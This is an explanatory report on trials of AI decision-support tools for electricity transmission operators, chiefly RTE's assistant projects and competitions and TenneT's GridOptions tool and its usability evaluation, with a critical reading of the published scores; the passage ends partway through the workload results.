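# Human-in-the-loop experiments with AI assistants for transmission grid operators

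## What do grid operators decide, and what would an AI assistant add?

A transmission grid is the high-voltage part of the electricity network. Its lines, transformers and substations carry power from generators to the edge of towns and factories, where lower-voltage networks take over. The company that runs the grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands. "Operator" on its own means a person in the TSO's control room who watches the power flows and steps in when part of the grid is about to carry too much power.

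Several research groups have written software that recommends what the operator should do at such a moment. Some have run human-in-the-loop trials, in which they put the software in front of people and observe or measure what happens, and others have prepared to. The main efforts come from RTE, TenneT, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic.

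### Why a line at 60% of its limit can be a problem

A grid must respect three limits at all times (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*). No line or transformer may carry too much current, the voltage must stay near its nominal value, and generation must match consumption. Congestion is an actual or forecast violation of the current limit, in which a line or transformer carries more power than it safely can.

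Current heats a power line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough the current can jump to the ground. Protection equipment therefore disconnects an overloaded line before that happens. The power it carried then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload one of those in turn. A large blackout can start with a single line and spread this way.

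Operators have to act before an overload happens, so they follow the N−1 rule, under which the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. They check this with contingency analysis, a computer simulation that removes pieces of equipment one at a time and recalculates the flows. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU rulebook for running transmission grids, requires every TSO to run this analysis at least every 15 minutes.

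Suppose two parallel lines connect a windy region to a city. Each is rated at 100 MW and carries 60 MW, so nothing looks wrong on the operator's screen. Then lightning trips one line, and all 120 MW moves to the other, which is now 20 MW over its rating and produces 44% more heat than it would at its limit. The grid was already breaking the N−1 rule before the lightning struck, when both lines were at 60%. Together the lines can deliver only 100 MW of their combined 200 MW rating, because the rest must be kept free in case one of them fails.

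Real grids have more lines than that. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) uses two planning models, one of which has 1,526 lines and other branches and 752 outage cases. A full analysis of that model covers over a million combinations of a branch and an outage.

### Redispatch and switching

A step that removes or prevents congestion is a remedial action, and most of what the assistants propose falls into two kinds.

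Redispatch changes how much power each plant generates. In the example, the TSO has a plant at the windy end produce 20 MW less and a plant near the city produce 20 MW more. The city still gets its power, but only 100 MW crosses the two lines, 50 MW on each. If one trips, the other carries exactly 100 MW and does not overload.

This works reliably, but the TSO has to pay for the more expensive replacement power. *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025), a monitoring report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, puts the cost of managing congestion in the EU in 2024 at €4.3 billion for 60 TWh of energy. That averages roughly €70 per MWh, so the 20 MW correction would cost about €1,400 per hour. The average is crude because prices vary widely between hours and countries.

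Switching, or topological action, changes the route the power takes without changing what the power plants produce. Lines and plants connect in a substation to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler can join two busbars or separate them. Suppose the substation at the windy end has a second busbar, with two more lines that reach the city by a longer route and have spare capacity. The operator opens the coupler and moves some of the wind farms to the second busbar, so that 20 MW more takes the longer route. The original two lines now carry 50 MW each, as they did after the redispatch, but every wind farm produces as much as before, so the operator has no redispatch to pay for.

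Topology changes are free, but they carry risks. The EU regulation requires TSOs to weigh the risk of failure or short-circuit that comes with them. Each open coupler also leaves the grid less interconnected than operators are used to, with new weak points. If the operator had left only one line on the second busbar, losing that line would have cut off the wind farms there, so the topology change itself would have broken the N−1 rule.

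The larger difficulty is finding the right switches. For their bigger grid, Westerbeck and colleagues counted 168,596 possible rearrangements of individual substations and 318 lines that could be taken out of service. Combining up to three rearrangements with up to two line outages gives about 10^19 candidate plans for a single moment. Their software tests tens of thousands of plans per second on graphics processors, so a complete search would take millions of years.

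### How operators find a fix today

Operators mostly rely on memory and trial. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE describe highly trained engineers who think of a remedial action from experience, try it by hand in a simulation tool, and try another if it fails. An operator can take months to learn how an unfamiliar part of the grid behaves. Software is much more advanced for redispatch than for switching. In the German planning process, according to *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), algorithms choose only the generator changes and the settings of phase-shifting transformers (devices that push power from one line towards another), and planners still work out the switching plan by hand. Westerbeck and colleagues report that planners in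 Germany typically have about 45 minutes for it, and those in Belgium aim to finish in under 30.

Timing also complicates the choice. Operators can switch a line quickly, but a power plant may need hours to start, so they must commit to some remedial actions early, based on a forecast that may turn out wrong. Marot and colleagues describe a small case with no clear answer, which they leave unresolved. At 7:00 an operator sees two possible problems in the forecast. One, around 9:00, has three possible remedies that would still work after the problem occurs. The other, around 8:30 in a neighbouring area, has only one, which must be applied beforehand, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. Applying it might make the first area less secure. Waiting might also be wise because a new simulation by 8:00 could show that the 9:00 problem has gone away.

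Renewable generation makes this work harder. Wind and solar farms are built where there is wind, sun and cheap land, often far from cities, so more power travels further over lines that the TSO built for a different pattern of flows. Germany has much of its wind in the north and large consumers in the south and west, and its congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024. Output also changes with the weather. An operator who has known for fifteen years which switch relieves which line may find that the flow now runs the other way on sunny afternoons. The current method depends on this kind of experience, which becomes less useful as the flows change.

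### What the software does

In these trials, an AI assistant is software that proposes remedial actions to an operator, who decides what to do. Control rooms already have software that finds problems, such as contingency analysis, which shows overloads in red but leaves the operator to work out a response. An assistant adds possible actions, usually with a simulation of how each would change the power flows.

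It can come by those answers in two quite different ways, and the label "AI" covers both.

A learned agent gets its proposals from a model, typically one trained by reinforcement learning. The model tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a reward for keeping the grid within limits, and over many attempts learns which actions suit which situations. Training is slow and takes a lot of computation, but it happens in advance, so the trained model can respond almost at once. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) monitors the live grid and proposes a set of switching actions in under three seconds. The operator evaluates them and confirms one, and the cycle repeats with the new state of the grid.

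An optimiser searches for a good plan from scratch each time, against a goal its designers wrote down, such as the least total overload, rather than learning from past cases. One example is Westerbeck and colleagues' program, which planners at two European TSOs are evaluating. It mutates and recombines switching plans, scores them with a fast approximate calculation, and runs the promising ones through a full simulation before a person sees them. A run takes just under 15 minutes, including about seven to load the grid data. TenneT's GridOptions, described by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, is also an optimiser. Some programs, such as the controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), try out a shortlist of actions in a simulator and compare the results, also without a learned decision rule.

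Learned agents are faster than optimisers, which matters in real-time operation. Marot and colleagues also criticised classical optimisation for making poor use of historical data and not reflecting how operators think, which makes operators less willing to accept it. But a learned agent is dependable only in situations that resemble its training, and renewables create situations unlike those of the past. An optimiser does not account for anything its designers left out of its goal. Westerbeck and colleagues, for example, leave out short-circuit and stability checks because they take too long to compute, and rely on operators to run them where necessary.

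With either kind of assistant, operators may see much the same thing on the screen, a few proposals with predicted flows. A trial's results on how operators handle these proposals may therefore carry over from one kind to the other, but its results on how often the advice was right will not.

There are also different ways to divide the work between the person and the software:

- In assistance mode, the AI proposes and the human decides.
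- In co-learning, the human and the AI each learn from the other over time.
- In teaming, the human and the AI refine a plan together in several rounds.

These labels vary between frameworks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which presents the AI4REALNET framework, treats co-learning as a form of joint decision-making and adds full AI control as a separate mode. Anything beyond assistance is still rare in practice.

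### Ways to test an assistant, and two questionnaires

In 2020 Marot and colleagues could find no standard protocol for evaluating AI assistants. Their suggestion was to compare the assistant with simpler tools on three counts: how well the task gets done, what the user learns, and how usable the thing is. Studies since then vary widely in how much they can establish about people. From weakest evidence to strongest, they run roughly like this:

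1. Simulated operator. A program stands in for the human, say by accepting any proposal above a certain score. This checks that the software works. What it shows about operators is whatever the programmer assumed about them.
2. Design workshop. Operators look at sketches or an early version and talk about what they need. Researchers find out quickly that a screen shows the wrong things, but they are collecting opinions about a tool that nobody has yet used under pressure.
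3. Guided walkthrough. Operators work through prepared cases on the real tool with a researcher beside them. Now they are using it, but there is no comparison with working without it, and people tend to be polite about a tool when its makers are in the room.
4. Simulator trial with and without the tool. Operators solve comparable problems both ways while researchers record time, errors and workload. If the tasks are equally hard and the order varies, a difference can be put down to the tool.
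5. Logged use in live operation. The tool runs in the control room and keeps a record of which proposals operators open, adopt and reject, on shifts where a mistake has consequences.

The order of the last two places is debatable. Live logs are more realistic, but a log alone is not enough to tell whether the operator would have found the same switching plan without the tool. A live trial that withheld the tool on some days would answer that, but it would also withhold help from people running a real grid.

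Studies of the third and fourth kind often hand out questionnaires at the end, and two of them are common enough to need explaining.

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, measures how demanding a person found a task. The person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. On the performance scale, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so a lower rating is better on every scale. In the simple version, the score is the average of the six ratings, so an operator who answers 70, 10, 60, 30, 65 and 35 gets 45. In the original version, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each rating is multiplied by the number of times its scale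 was picked, and the sum is divided by 15 to give the score. The two versions can give different scores for the same answers, so comparing studies requires knowing which version each one used.

An assistant meant to reduce operators' workload should lower their scores on NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. The lowest scores are not obviously desirable in a control room, though, because an operator with nothing to do may have lost track of the grid.

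The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised at about the same time, concerns the tool itself. It consists of ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, such as that the system was easy to use or needlessly complex. The person marks agreement with each from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts 1 from the mark for each favourable statement, subtracts the mark from 5 for each unfavourable one, and multiplies the sum of the results by 2.5. This produces a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, but it isn't a percentage. The average across the many products that researchers have tested is about 68, so the 50 that results from marking 3 throughout is a poor score. People can also give a high score to a tool whose advice is bad.

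## What has RTE learned from designing an assistant with its operators?

RTE has worked on an assistant for its control rooms since 2020. It published a design paper, ran a programming competition, and spent four years on a joint project with an aircraft maker, a telecoms company and the French railways. In the joint project, operators discussed scenarios and mock-ups of the screen. So RTE has learned something about how operators want an assistant to behave. It has much less evidence on whether an assistant helps them run the grid, because there are no known results from operators using a finished version.

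### One list of tasks instead of dozens of screens

In their 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues argue that operators have too much to watch and too many switches to choose from. Control rooms have grown by adding applications and screens, and each application raises its own alarms in its own format. The operator must work out which alarms belong together, which is most urgent and what to do. They write that this was manageable with up to ten applications but breaks down as the grid gets more variable and runs closer to its limits.

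They propose "hypervision", in which software combines the information from all these applications into one list of tasks. A task might be an overload forecast for 9:00 on a particular line. The operator would see its priority, the time left to solve it, the context needed to find the cause, recent related events, the colleagues involved, and some possible actions with their expected effects. Each task would also include a record of the operator's decision, and these records could later be used to train the assistant.

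Operators could pause a task, share it with a colleague, add their own tasks or reorder the list. Marot and colleagues want this manual control partly because the software may rank problems badly. In the 7:00 example from the previous section, the list would show two tasks, probably with the 8:30 problem on top because its only remedy is about to expire. The operator would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

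The second part of the design is two-way interaction, in which either the operator or the assistant can start an exchange and the assistant learns from the operator's replies. An operator could tell the assistant that a line is under maintenance for a certain period, and it would take that into account. If a proposal depended on a poor wind forecast, the assistant would show this next to the proposal. After each action it would report how the grid developed, since operators currently get little feedback on the results of their decisions. In a tense situation it should interrupt less often, use fewer words and be easy to dismiss.

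Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for a control room. If the recommendations are persuasive, staff may lean on them and gradually lose their knowledge of the grid, which they would need most when the software fails. To counter this, the paper recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. It also recommends starting the assistant on routine, time-consuming tasks, where trust is easier to build. These recommendations conflict slightly, because operators get much of their practice from routine tasks.

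Marot and colleagues report no test with operators. They draw on psychology, on other industries and on guidelines for consumer software, so their recommendations are best read as hypotheses.

### An attention budget for a simulated operator

RTE also ran a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which teams submitted programs to operate a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator, Grid2Op, as the main contribution of the 2020 edition. In the early editions, the programs acted alone. The 2021 edition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), added a rough stand-in for an operator.

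The idea was that an imperfect agent can still be useful if the operator knows when to take over. Each agent therefore had to send an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions, and identify which of three areas of the grid the trouble would start in. Too many alarms wear the operator out, while too few leave them disengaged and then suddenly in charge of a problem they know nothing about.

The competition drew 100 participants. The organisers tested each agent on 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps, on a third of a standard test grid. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. The agent could change generation or choose among more than 70,000 switching actions. The week ended early if any customer lost power, which the paper treats as a blackout.

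To represent the operator's limited attention, the organisers gave each agent a budget, b, which changed at every step t:

- b(t+1) = b(t) − 1 if the agent sent an alarm
- b(t+1) = b(t) + 1.5/288 if it did not, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovered 1.5 alarms per day. An agent needed a budget of at least 1 to send an alarm. Starting from a full budget, it could send three in a row and then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

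Each week then received an alarm score:

- 100 if there was no blackout
- 100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) × F if there was a blackout and the agent had sent an alarm m minutes before it, with m between 10 and 60. F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not.
- −200 if there was a blackout and no valid alarm

The organisers judged 35 minutes to be the ideal warning time. With less than 10 minutes, an operator has no time to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead is too vague to be useful. The alarm score made up 30% of the final score, and a score for operating cost made up the other 70%.

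The published results don't quite fit this formula. One alarm 45 minutes before a blackout earned 56 points, but the formula gives 60 for the right area and 40 for the wrong one. All nine valid alarms by the top two agents fit if the fraction is squared, so the competition probably used 100 × (1 − ((35 − m)/25)²) × F. If so, eight of the nine alarms were for the wrong area. Marot and colleagues also conclude that the agents were poor at locating the failure.

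| | Xd_silly (1st) | SupremaciaChina (2nd) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm beforehand | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched up to four actions ahead and sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up used a trained model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate, but it reacted to almost any overload, so it ran out of budget more often.

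Even the winning agent would have taken up much of an operator's time. Its alarm rate and the length of its runs imply that it raised roughly 80 alarms in total, which gave usable warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real trouble that the agent then fixed, but an operator would have had to look into every one. Three blackouts came without a valid alarm.

Marot and colleagues then tested how well simple alarm rules work. Their first rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never acts, but in only 10 when paired with an agent that tries to fix problems. A better rule, which simulated the loss of certain lines in advance, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

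A simple rule can spot a passive agent's failures because their causes are obvious. A more capable agent solves the obvious problems, so the rule raises false alarms on those and misses the complicated failures that remain. If this holds more generally, it will get harder, as assistants improve, to tell operators when not to trust them.

The paper is about whether operators can come to trust a learned agent, but the competition could not test this because no operator took part. Only an alarm budget stood in for the operator. Nobody received the alarms or took over, so a good alarm could not prevent a blackout. Each alarm also used the same amount of the budget whether or not it was useful, although Marot and colleagues write that a relevant warning should strengthen the operator's relationship with the agent and an irrelevant one weaken it. A real operator might stop reading the alarms after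 a bad week, or might prefer three false alarms to one failure without warning. The organisers chose the 35 minutes and the 1.5 alarms per day themselves.

The competition shows that teams will build warnings into their agents if doing so raises their score, but these warnings were not yet good enough in 2021. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough.

### Four rounds of workshops

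RTE's operators were involved in a different project, Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant (CAB). IRT SystemX (2020), a French research institute for digital engineering, launched the 48-month project with RTE, Dassault Aviation, Orange and SNCF. RTE wanted help for its operators, Dassault for business-jet pilots, Orange for the staff who supervise telecoms and IT systems, and SNCF for railway supervisors. According to IRT SystemX's *Providing support in augmented decision making for complex steering systems*, RTE's assistant was meant to adapt to each operator's expertise and to how critical the situation was, and to help when one shift hands over to the next.

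The partners wanted one platform that all four could reuse cheaply. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes how they designed it. The team had to agree on a shared vocabulary. For a problem that needs intervention, RTE says "constraint", SNCF and Orange say "incident", and Dassault says "failure", so the team settled on "event". RTE's word for a remedial action, "parade", became "solution".

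In the first round of workshops, operators or other experts from each company went through their tasks, tools and difficulties. The team also interviewed people and observed them at work. In the second round, the team presented a scenario for how the assistant would deal with an event. RTE's event was a possible overload on a line, for which the assistant recommended solutions. In the third round, operators saw a bare sketch of a screen with four zones and said what should go in them. The fourth round had the same participants as the third and used interactive mock-ups filled with data from each company's own field.

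Operators confirmed most of the functions and corrected some. The team had planned a single function to determine the context of an event, and afterwards split it into one for time and one for place. It also split "recommend" into one function for procedures and one for solutions. The second split makes sense because an operator may know what to do about an overload and want only the right steps, or may not know which switches would help.

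The most important decision was to have the assistant give recommendations and background information only when the operator asks for them. The operator can apply a recommendation or come up with a different solution. The team adopted this rule after the third round, though Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues do not say whether operators had asked for it.

This is narrower than the 2020 design, in which either side could start an exchange, and unlike the competition, which rewarded agents for interrupting. An operator who has to ask can first form a view of the problem, which should reduce anchoring on the first answer on the screen, one of the biases Marot and colleagues say an assistant should help with. But an operator who wrongly thinks a problem is minor, or is too busy to think about it, may never ask. Only a trial comparing the two arrangements could show which effect is larger.

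The workshops provide limited evidence about operators. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and they say little about what operators objected to or why. Participants were also judging a tool they had not yet used, as in any design workshop. Looking for needs shared by four professions may also have drawn attention away from needs specific to the grid, although the team adapted each scenario and mock-up to the company concerned.

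The design also covered only part of the job. The team defined twelve scenarios, including anticipating events, managing several at once and organising tasks, but by the 2024 paper it had worked out only how to manage a single event. The 7:00 example involves both anticipation and several events at once, so the situations that motivated the 2020 design had largely not been addressed.

### The missing evaluation

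When it launched the project, IRT SystemX said the aim was to "define and evaluate" an intelligent cockpit. In 2024 the final prototype was still under development, and Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues named evaluating it with end users as the next step. IRT SystemX now lists the project as completed.

Searches in French and English for the project, the software and its designers found no published evaluation of the assistant as of October 2026. RTE may well have run one internally, since companies have little reason to publish tests of their own control-room tools. But without published information on participants, tasks or results, people outside RTE can't tell whether operators found the finished assistant useful or ever used it on realistic problems.

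The project's software became InteractiveAI, an open-source platform for building assistants. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) lists eight scientific papers and four transfers of the technology, to RTE, Orange, Flatlandet and enliteAI, and says that AI4REALNET builds on the platform. The page attributes "more effective use of the assistant" to a design that takes human factors into account, but it gives no measurements. The transfers show that other organisations wanted the code, which is fairly weak evidence that operators would want the assistant.

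### Competition agents turned into assistants

Meanwhile, some L2RPN competitors started to present their agents as assistants. The best documented agent is from enliteAI, a Vienna company that won the 2022 edition. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method known from chess and Go. The agent tries sequences of switching actions in a simulator, and a neural network learns which are worth exploring. To keep the computation for training manageable, the team cut the 72,958 possible switching actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had picked most often.

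They tested the agent on 52 simulated weeks, each with ten different sets of random line failures. With redispatch and cuts to renewable output alone, the grid survived 74.5% of the time steps. When the agent combined these with switching, the grid survived 82.1%, and the average amount of redispatch and curtailment fell from 988 MW to 396 MW. These results are from 2022, and the software had full control of a simulated grid, so they give little indication of how much it would help an experienced operator.

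enliteAI then put the same agent behind a web page, which is the real-time assistant described in the previous section. Dorfer and colleagues report that it produces its ranked list of switching actions in under one second, against the three seconds in the company's 2023 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*.

Both figures are computing times, and neither paper reports a test with operators. Reading the list, checking the candidates and choosing one is likely to take a person far longer than three seconds. An operator who simulates every proposal may save little time compared with testing their own ideas.

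The agent in the 2023 paper has a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favors switching over redispatch. On simulated days with congestion, the agent at 0.5 used 57% as many switching operations as a switching-only plan and 20% as much redispatch as a redispatch-only plan, and it left less congestion than either. An operator could adjust this setting without understanding the trained model, and a TSO that wants less frequent switching could lower it.

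RTE was also considering having its assistant check what happens if the forecast is wrong. The company planned switching actions for one forecast, then tested them with the wind changed by 10% everywhere, or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west of the grid. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share made it much worse than doing nothing would have, with overloads the paper describes as potentially disastrous. A ranking based on the forecast alone would not show which actions are sensitive to forecast errors, so this check seems at least as useful to an operator as a faster answer.

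RTE's next competition design updated the simulator and its data to represent a carbon-free power system, which is harder to control, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). In the 2023 edition, agents also had to limit the carbon emissions from their own actions, as a contestant explains in Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024).

Another 2023 entry came from the French company La Javaness, which trained its agent to imitate the decisions of experienced operators. In *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, its developer, Dang, says the company is turning it into an assistant that suggests three switching actions, which the operator can accept, adjust or discard. Operators may accept these suggestions more readily because they resemble what a colleague would do. For the same reason, the agent may be of little help when the grid behaves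 in a way no colleague has seen. Dang also reports a 40% cut in routine analysis time, but this is a developer's claim about its own product.

Some of RTE's more recent work concerns the studies that engineers do away from real-time control. RTE's advertisement for a six-month internship from March 2026, *Stage – Assistant Intelligent pour les études d'exploitation électrique*, describes an assistant for operating studies as part of a research programme called Smart Cockpit Interactif. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents run simulation tools for the user. It is meant for trainees as well as experts, because experienced operators have less and less time to teach newcomers. A trainee could explore how the grid behaves without first mastering each tool's interface. This could build the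 knowledge Marot and colleagues worried about losing, or let trainees skip it, depending on how much of the reasoning the software leaves to them.

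## What did TenneT find when every user of its GridOptions tool was tested?

TenneT's published work is further along than RTE's. By 2024 its assistant, GridOptions, was running in a Dutch control room, where it proposes switching plans to eight senior operators. All eight took part in an evaluation published in 2025, which gives decent evidence that the dashboard is easy to use. They could work with it, mostly without help, and those who rated its usability rated it very highly, though four of the six headline scores come from only three operators. Nobody compared the operators' decisions with and without the tool, so there is very little evidence on whether it leads to better ones.

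### How GridOptions finds its plans

The Dutch grid is so congested that TenneT turns away new customers in a growing number of regions and regularly postpones maintenance. In 2024 Viebahn and colleagues described a first version of GridOptions for part of the 110 kV grid where land is cheap and many solar parks want to connect. Operators there can rearrange nine substations to deal with new flow patterns.

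The tool plans a whole day at once. On the evening before, operators check the forecast for the next day, and they can wait about an hour for suggestions. A plan consists of an arrangement of the nine substations for every time step of that day. The search has five stages:

1. The program calculates the power flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step, both with the grid intact and after each possible outage. It uses a fast approximation. An arrangement may have at most three open couplers and must keep at least two lines on each busbar. No single outage may cut off part of the grid.
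2. It discards arrangements that overload something and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then turns to the time step with the fewest picks so far and repeats. The team calls this "Tetris selection".
3. It joins the remaining arrangements into day plans. Each move from one time step to the next has a cost, and a shortest-path algorithm, like the one in a route planner, finds the cheapest way through the day.
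4. It repeats this many times with different weights on the costs, and adds the simplest plans, which keep one arrangement all day.
5. It groups the plans by the substations they use and keeps the best few from each group, about 20 to 30 in total. The simulator that TenneT uses in its normal operations then recalculates these in full.

The third stage scores plans on five goals: low loading with the grid intact, low loading after an outage, few switching moments, few open couplers, and small changes from one arrangement to the next. These goals conflict. In a simplified example, plan A peaks at 98% of a line's limit and takes two switching moves, while plan B peaks at 88% and takes six. If each move counts as much as one percentage point of loading, A scores 100 and B scores 94, and the lower score is better, so the program prefers B. If each move counts as much as four points, A scores 106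 and B scores 112, so it prefers A. No single weighting is correct, so the program tries many and leaves the choice to the operator.

Grouping by substation matters for a similar reason. Without it, the operator might get 25 versions of the same plan, all unusable if a crew is working in the substation they depend on.

GridOptions is an optimiser and has no trained model, although its designers call it "AI-based" and mention machine learning as a way to speed it up later.

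The operator sees a table of plans. For each time step, it shows the highest loading with the grid intact and after an outage, how many substations to change and how many couplers are open. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The default plan keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it works. On an example day in the 2024 paper, there were many hours when an outage would have overloaded the grid under the default plan. An alternative that switched only two substations in the morning removed nearly all of these overloads. The operator can open the line-by-line results for any hour, or a drawing of each substation that shows which switches to move.

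### A fixed list in the control room

The first version TenneT deployed used a fixed shortlist of plans, and each day it only recalculated how they would perform under the new forecast. The search for new plans ran offline on data from past days, and the team expected to update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

Viebahn and colleagues give two reasons: the search took too long, and a fresh set of plans every day would have overloaded the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it on a real grid. Even an instant search would not solve the second problem, because an assistant can produce new plans much faster than people can learn to trust them. A short list of familiar plans may therefore be more useful. But a fixed list is weakest on unusual days, when a new idea would help most.

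The benefits reported so far come from simulation. Fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A 15% cut would bring a line forecast at 115% of its limit down to 98%. Viebahn and colleagues write that the proposed plans are significantly better than those operators often consider, but they don't show the comparison and leave the detailed analysis to a later article.

Neither they nor the 2025 evaluation reports how often operators opened GridOptions, chose one of its plans or carried one out. "Deployed in a control room" therefore means only that the tool was available there and that operators knew how to use it. They could have used it to change the grid's topology every week or hardly ever.

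*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a TU Delft master's thesis for which Viebahn was the company mentor, adds a little more detail. Koster spent two half-shifts, about eight hours, in the control room, where he watched eight operators, both senior and regular, and talked with four of them. He describes GridOptions as being at an early stage of development and says operators consult it to compare its options with their own judgement. They cannot enter a plan of their own and see how it would do. Operators told him that forecasts, which come only every one to three hours, go out of date too quickly to be much use in real time.

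He also watched an overload that the forecast had missed. Loading on one branch rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit. The senior operator tested two ways to reroute the power, but neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long, so the operator isolated part of the grid, which relieved the overload but temporarily gave up N−1 security. The operator then arranged for two producers to cut output to offset a 50 MW surplus. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

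GridOptions played no part in this event. It works from the forecast, so it would presumably have had no problem to solve. Although this is only one event, it illustrates a limit of the tool. GridOptions can help operators prepare for the congestion they expect, but much of the pressure in a control room comes from congestion that the forecast missed.

Leyli-abadi, Viebahn and colleagues describe GridOptions as one of the first AI-based tools to reach a TSO's control room, but they note that it is separate from the other control-room software and gives no measure of its uncertainty or reliability. They want it shown to work in assistance mode before anyone tries co-learning or teaming.

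It is unclear what has happened to GridOptions since. *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), a case study by the open-source energy software foundation LF Energy, describes a new TenneT platform that runs security calculations at least ten times faster than the old one. TenneT is also developing an operator interface called Nexus, which should show security and congestion information in one view. The case study lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion but does not mention GridOptions. This measure could be a later version of the tool or a separate project.

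### Two waves of sessions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) aimed to test GridOptions with few resources and in several ways at once. They held every session in the control room, with one operator at a time.

In the first wave, each of the eight senior operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Each then did a cognitive walkthrough, a usability test in which researchers break a task into small steps and check whether the user takes the right action at each one. The walkthrough had 11 sub-tasks, and an operator could complete each one alone, complete it with help, or fail it by giving up or wrongly believing it was done.

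For the second wave, the researchers chose three of the eight users, two who had done excellently in the walkthrough and one who had done less well. Each carried out a few broader tasks freely while the researchers recorded the interaction. Afterwards they filled in the NASA-TLX and SUS questionnaires.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 | High |
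| Trust | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 | Moderate |
| Usability (SUS) | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 | Excellent |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 | Minimal |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 | Perfect match |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 | Very high |

The highest scores, including the 91.7 for usability, all come from the group of three. The abstract correctly states that the complete user population took part and that the tool scored highly on almost all measures, but a reader could easily conclude that the 91.7 came from eight operators.

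The researchers chose two strong performers so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the later measures. This is reasonable for studying how practised users work, but it is a bad way to measure usability, because SUS partly measures how quickly people learn a tool and how much support they need. The two operators who needed the most help in the walkthrough would have been the most informative people to ask, but at most one of them was in the second wave.

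The ± figures also look wrong. Viebahn and colleagues present them as standard deviations, which measure how far the operators' scores spread around the average. But four of the eight operators completed the walkthrough perfectly. If those four scored 100 and the average was 90, the other four averaged 80, and the standard deviation cannot be much below 10. For usability, SUS scores come in steps of 2.5, so the three scores closest together that average 91.7 are 90, 92.5 and 92.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. It is 0.5 if calculated before the final multiplication by 2.5, so the researchers probably rescaled the average but not the standard deviation. The error hardly matters for usability, but for task success it hides a real difference between operators, and the same may be true of trust.

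### Who needed help

The walkthrough results by operator are more useful than the average:

- Operators 1 to 4 completed all 11 sub-tasks without help.
- Operators 5 and 6 managed alone until the last sub-tasks, on the substation drawings, where they asked a question.
- Operators 7 and 8 asked for help more often but reached the end.

Nobody failed a sub-task, which is a good result for a group with little experience of AI, most of whom had only recently been introduced to the tool. The result is partly due to a researcher being there to answer questions. An operator who gets stuck on the evening shift, with no researcher to ask, may close the tool and go back to the old method.

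The substation drawings show the operator which switches to move. Two people who could otherwise use the tool on their own had trouble with these drawings, which would be an obvious part of the interface to improve.

The walkthrough tested whether operators could find their way along a path the researchers had written down, so an operator could score 100 and still pick a plan that an experienced colleague would reject.

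### A workload of zero

All three operators in the second wave used ten-point scales to rate the tool's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration very low and their own performance very high. Their score of 0.0 with no spread implies that all three gave the most favourable mark on all six scales.

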